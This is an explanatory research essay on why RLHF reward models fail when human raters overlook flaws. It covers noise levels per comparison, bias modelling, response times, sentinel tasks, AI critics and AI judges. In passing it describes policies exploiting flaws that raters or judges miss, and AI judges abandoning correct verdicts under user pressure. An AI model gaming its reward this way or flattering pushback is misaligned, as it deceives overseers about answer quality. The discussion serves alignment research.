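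When scores rise while quality falls, inattentive raters aren't necessarily the cause, since the same thing happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments without any raters. One test is to have raters compare the policy's new outputs with its earlier ones. If they prefer the earlier ones, the reward model has scored unfamiliar answers wrongly, and training it on the new votes should help. If they prefer the new ones but a thorough check finds them worse, the raters are making the mistake, and adding their votes to the training data would reinforce it.

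## What can replace or repair the assumption of uniform noise?

A developer who suspects that raters have missed a flaw could collect votes from more raters or stop fitting a single score to each answer. Neither step helps if no rater notices the flaw.

### More votes and richer preference models

If raters pay no attention to a difference (β = 0), their votes have the same probabilities whichever answer is better. Xing proves that no test can then guarantee an error rate below one half, however many votes it uses. Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help either, unless it makes raters pay more attention to the difference.

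Some newer methods learn the probability that each answer beats each other answer, instead of giving each answer a single score. This lets them represent cyclic preferences. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. In the earlier three-answer example, the Bradley-Terry fit put B first although raters preferred A to both B and C. These methods would choose A, because a policy that always writes A wins most of its comparisons.

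It would not fix the problem in the example with two qualities, where raters give the hidden quality h only a fifth of its proper weight. Their preferences contain no cycles, but 65% of the raters prefer the worse answer, so a model that reproduces their preferences perfectly will favor it. To do better, a developer has to add the attention multiplier, the default or the reward itself, none of which the votes contain.

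### A noise level for each comparison

If the developer knew β for every pair, the fit could use σ(βΔ) with that pair's β. In the three-answer example, the log odds of ε, ε and 5ε would then give the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1, and the cycle would disappear. A vote of 55 to 45 at β = 0.05 would give a gap of 4 instead of 0.2.

But dividing by a small β also magnifies any default lean. If raters in the second case lean toward the worse answer by 0.3, the log odds fall from 0.2 to −0.1, and the corrected fit scores the better answer 2 points below the worse one.

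In practice, the developer has to estimate β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lists earlier methods that base it on the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the comparison. Its own method uses a language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method sets

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

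where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how steeply β falls as D rises.

The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with an answer typical of the bias. Instead of collecting human votes, they assigned the labels themselves, usually labeling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used its scores to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model chose the correct answer on new questions. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

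| Biased labels for each correct label | β = 1 for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, neither random values of β nor other fixed values did better than a fixed β of 1. The judge's values work because they depend on which answer the rater chose. Suppose three raters prefer the biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. The best fit gives the correct answer a higher score only if β for its one vote is more than three times β for each opposing vote. If β is 0.9 for the correct vote and 0.1 for each of the others, the correct answer scores 1.7 higher.

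A low β for the whole pair would have a different effect. With β = 1 for all four votes, the biased answer leads by log 3, or 1.1. With β = 0.1 for all four, the best-fitting lead is 11, because the formula treats a three-to-one majority among inattentive raters as evidence of a very large gap. (A neural network that trains only briefly on the pair won't get that far.)

If all four raters prefer the biased answer, no positive β puts the correct one ahead. A low β reduces a suspect vote's effect on the reward model, so votes on other pairs can have more influence, but the suspect vote still counts in favor of the flawed answer.

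In this experiment, the missing information came from the judge and from the minority of correct labels. The researchers also used some questions with known answers to calibrate the judge and choose θ and k. The judge's ability to recognize each bias limited the gains. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

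The paper argues that the method tolerates a poor judge, because β still did more good than harm on average after the researchers added random noise to the judge's estimates. But they didn't train new models with the noisy estimates, so the results for those four biases are better evidence. A judge could also mistake an unusual taste for a bias, and the paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism. If a judge can reliably identify an invented study, the developer can tell the raters about it and ask them to vote again.

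### A model of the raters' mistakes

A developer can model how raters go wrong and use that model to infer their preferences from their choices, instead of discounting suspect votes. *Human irrationality* found that a bias can make behavior more informative if the learner models it correctly. It also found that assuming Boltzmann rationality can do more harm than the biases themselves.

In one of its simulations, a driver merges between two cars, and the learner has to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so the learner gains 0.004 units of information out of the 1.39 needed to identify the reward function. A driver who plans three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and merges otherwise. The learner gains 0.70 units from this driver, provided that it correctly models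 how far ahead the driver plans.

In other simulations, a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Learners with a rough model of the bias often beat the Boltzmann learner, even when they assumed the wrong strength of bias or the wrong form of shortsightedness.

The two-quality example gives a similar result for raters. Because raters give h a fifth of its weight, the reward model learns v + 0.4h instead of v + 2h. If the two qualities are uncorrelated, it misorders 23% of pairs. A developer who knows the right fraction can correct the error completely by multiplying the learned weight on h by five. A wrong guess can still reduce the error. A developer who thinks the fraction is one half gets v + 0.8h, which misorders 14% of pairs, and one who thinks it is a tenth gets v + 4h, which misorders 7%.

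An unnecessary correction can also do harm. If the correct weight for h is only 0.4, the votes look exactly the same, and multiplying the weight by five makes a perfect score misorder 23% of pairs. Nobody can tell from the votes which developer is right. The correction also multiplies any sampling error in the weight by five, and it works only if the reward model can recognize h in an answer.

A developer can subtract a default in the same way. In the polished-answer example at λ = 1, the log odds of choosing the polished answer over the plain one are 5.0 if the polished answer is sound and 2.0 if it is flawed. Subtracting any number between 2 and 5 correctly ranks the plain answer below the sound polished answer and above the flawed one. Subtracting the exact default, 4.0, also makes the gaps between the answers the right size.

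But the default changes with the raters' experience. If the share of flawed answers rises from 10% to 20% and raters learn of it, they become more suspicious and the default falls to 1.4. The log odds for a sound polished answer are then 2.4. A developer who still subtracts 4.0 gets −1.6, so the reward model ranks sound polished answers below plain ones.

The shortsighted driver's behavior was informative because it still varied with the reward. But at λ = 2, the rater picks the polished answer every time, flawed or not, so we can't infer the flaw from the votes, even with a perfect model of the rater.

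### Response times

People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better, so response time may indicate how large the gap is. Most methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, the rater's evidence starts at zero and drifts toward the better answer at a rate equal to the gap Δ, with random fluctuations. The rater decides when the evidence reaches an upper or lower boundary.

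*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at ½ and −½. The probability of choosing the better answer is then σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The average time is

tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ).

The evidence drifts by Δ per unit of time, so its average final position equals Δ times the average time. A developer can therefore estimate the gap Δ by counting each vote as ½ or −½ and dividing the average vote by the average time.

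| Gap Δ | Chooses the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |

When the reward gap between two options grows from 5 to 10, the votes barely change, but the average response time halves. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a related result for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. With votes alone, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but adding response times makes it grow only polynomially. They designed their training objective so that small errors in the estimated average times have little effect on the learned reward, and they tested the approach on preferences between images.

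*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times to help a reward model adapt to a new group of people from a few of their comparisons, without further training. The paper proves that no such reward model can adapt to every possible group from votes alone, and that response times remove this obstacle if the drift-diffusion model holds.

These results assume that raters gather evidence at a rate that depends only on the gap. If attention β scales the gap Δ, that rate, the drift, is βΔ. A pair with a gap of 4 at β = 0.05 then has the same drift as a pair with a gap of 0.2 at β = 1, and both pairs have the same distributions of votes and response times. In this model, response times therefore don't distinguish a near tie from a large gap that raters couldn't resolve, although Xing recommends them for that purpose.

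A fast answer can also mean that the rater made no effort. Suppose a hurried rater stops when the evidence reaches 0.1 instead of ½. At a gap of 1, this rater is right only 55% of the time but answers about 23 times as fast as one who stops at ½. A developer who assumes boundaries at ½ will estimate a gap of 5 instead of 1. A rater who always picks the polished answer at a glance would make that answer look even better.

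*ResponseRank* avoids assuming an exact relationship between response time and strength of preference. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It treats a comparison with no others to rank it against as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model to perform as well. It lost this advantage when the researchers shuffled the response times.

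Ranking within annotators doesn't help when the same person puts more effort into some pairs than others. Suppose a rater accepts four polished answers at a glance, then spends ten minutes on a fifth and finds that it cites an invented study. The vote against the fifth answer is the best informed, but *ResponseRank* treats it as the weakest preference of the five because it took the longest.

For language models, the researchers tested agreement between annotators, instead of response time, as the sign of a strong preference. Agreement has the same weakness when raters share a blind spot. If they all miss the invented study, they agree completely, and the method gives the flawed answer an especially large lead.

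### Paying raters to look

Developers can also try to change the raters' behavior. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people who check an AI system's suggestions and correct the mistakes they catch. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e. The person finds this effort as unpleasant as losing e²/2 in pay.

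If each correct result earns R, the person's expected gain is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2,

which is highest at e = Rp. Someone who never checks is still right whenever the AI is, so effort pays off only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. Catching half of the mistakes (e = 0.5) requires R = 0.5/p. Paying for accuracy on a random sample of tasks doesn't avoid the problem, because the AI is usually right in the sample too.

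Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the developer deliberately gives the person a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus b for catching it. If a share ρ of the tasks are sentinels and the person can't tell which, the person's best effort is e = ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, e is 0.5, so the person catches half of the mistakes and earns an average bonus of 0.25 per task.

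| AI error rate | Pay per correct result | Average sentinel bonus per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 |

More elaborate payment rules don't solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves. For a rater who values each extra dollar equally, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p).

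The proof assumes that pay is never negative. If the developer could fine contractors, a fine of 500 for each mistake at an error rate of 0.1% would also produce an effort of 0.5, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. But few contractors would accept a small chance of losing a thousand times their usual pay.

The same reasoning applies to raters who compare answers, with polish in place of the AI's suggestion. Planted flaws could help even without a bonus, because the rater at λ = 1 checks more when flaws are more common. If the developer plants a flaw in one of every nine sound polished answers, the share of polished answers with a flaw rises from 10% to 20%. Once the rater has learned the new rate, they miss 36% of flaws instead of 88%. The developer can also use the planted flaws to measure the raters' attention and default. The votes on altered answers need corrected labels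 before they go into the training data.

Yin and colleagues estimate from experiments that their scheme achieves the same statistical precision with about 80% less money on opinion surveys and 70% less on protein data. They calculated each person's effort from the formulas above instead of observing it, so these savings depend on the assumed behavior. Real people may respond much less to a larger bonus, as the students in Dean and Neligh's experiments did.

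Raters must not be able to recognize a sentinel without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest making sentinels by altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes people caught in the past. Past mistakes look more natural, but they include only the kinds that somebody noticed. Raters who earn bonuses for finding invented studies may search for those and neglect everything else.

### Making checks easier

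Lowering the information cost lets raters find more flaws with the same effort, which is an advantage over paying them more. Xing mentions several proposals for doing this. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate tasks that are too difficult to judge alone. Xing's bounds imply that such help is useful to the extent that it raises β on the comparisons that matter.

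In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people can see information that is normally hidden. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. The researchers wanted them to judge the clips either by the points earned or by how close the vehicle's decisions came to the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from the goal may earn more points than the vehicle in the other clip despite making worse decisions.

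When the interface displayed the relevant figure for each clip, people's choices closely followed whichever standard the researchers had chosen. Training people to use a standard also worked well, except when they had to apply it in a new task, possibly because that was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

The researchers could display these figures only because they had designed the reward function themselves, so the result is a best case. It suggests that people use relevant information when it takes no effort to find. It also shows that an interface can strongly influence the criterion people apply, since they adopted either standard depending on what they saw. For example, a tool that displays the number of citations in an answer might lead raters to value citations more, even if the cited studies don't exist.

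AI critiques can introduce errors as well as catch them. In the polished-answer example, always picking the polished answer gives an average payoff of 0.70. Suppose an AI critic flags 80% of flawed polished answers and 10% of sound ones. Rejecting every flagged answer raises the average payoff to 0.77. But if the critic flags 20% of sound answers instead of 10%, the payoff drops to 0.68, and the rater would do better to ignore the critic.

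A rater gains more by using the flags to decide what to check. Suppose a full check takes effort equivalent to 0.3 in payoff. Without the critic, checking would raise the average payoff by only 0.2, so the rater never checks. With the first critic, a flagged answer has a 47% chance of containing the flaw, and checking it raises the expected payoff by 0.53. The rater then checks the 17% of polished answers that are flagged, and picks the wrong answer in 2% of pairs instead of 10%. The remaining errors all come from flaws the critic missed, which training could still reinforce.

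A critique can also be persuasive and wrong. In Xing's formula, it may raise β by pointing to evidence, but it may also shift the default toward the answer it supports. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the rule violations in figures they believed an AI had suggested, so raters may accept a critic's false claims when they are hard to check. An experiment on assisted checking should therefore include sound answers with false critiques and report how often raters reject those answers. Otherwise, a critic that makes raters reject every answer would appear perfect.

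### AI judges

An AI judge can read a long answer in seconds and doesn't get tired. With the right tools, it can also run code or search for a citation, so it may be able to get the information it needs much more easily than a person can. But its judgments can still be unstable or wrong.

Wu repeated the experiment on swapped answers with fifteen language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied calmly as if the model had chosen the other answer, and asked what made that answer better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. The human raters had objected far less often than the models, but they could no longer see the original pair, whereas the models still had the whole conversation in their input.

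Wu next had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had previously caught the error by comparing the claim with its own written explanation. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

Pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly named the model's choice, but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. Half of the models switched to that answer at least 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two that were affected by a coding error.

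The experiment shows that many AI judges change their verdicts when someone disagrees. It doesn't test whether they find hidden flaws, and changing a verdict isn't always a mistake, since the first one may have been wrong. In an automated pipeline, a judge usually gives one verdict and nobody argues with it, so the results on disagreement may matter less there. They would matter in a debate, where AI systems try to persuade the judge.

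The bias experiment provides better evidence on what AI judges miss. Its main judge picked out the biased answer 82% of the time overall, but did hardly better than chance on four of the 29 biases. A developer who looked only at the overall figure wouldn't notice those four failures. A policy that can produce answers with those biases could exploit them just as it exploits flaws that people don't check for.

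Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so asking more copies adds little. Human raters help more if they miss different flaws than the model does. If people miss half of the flaws and an AI judge misses a fifth, together they miss 10% if their errors are independent, but 20% if people also miss everything the judge misses. Pairs on which people and the judge disagree are therefore good candidates for a thorough check, though agreement doesn't show that an answer is sound.
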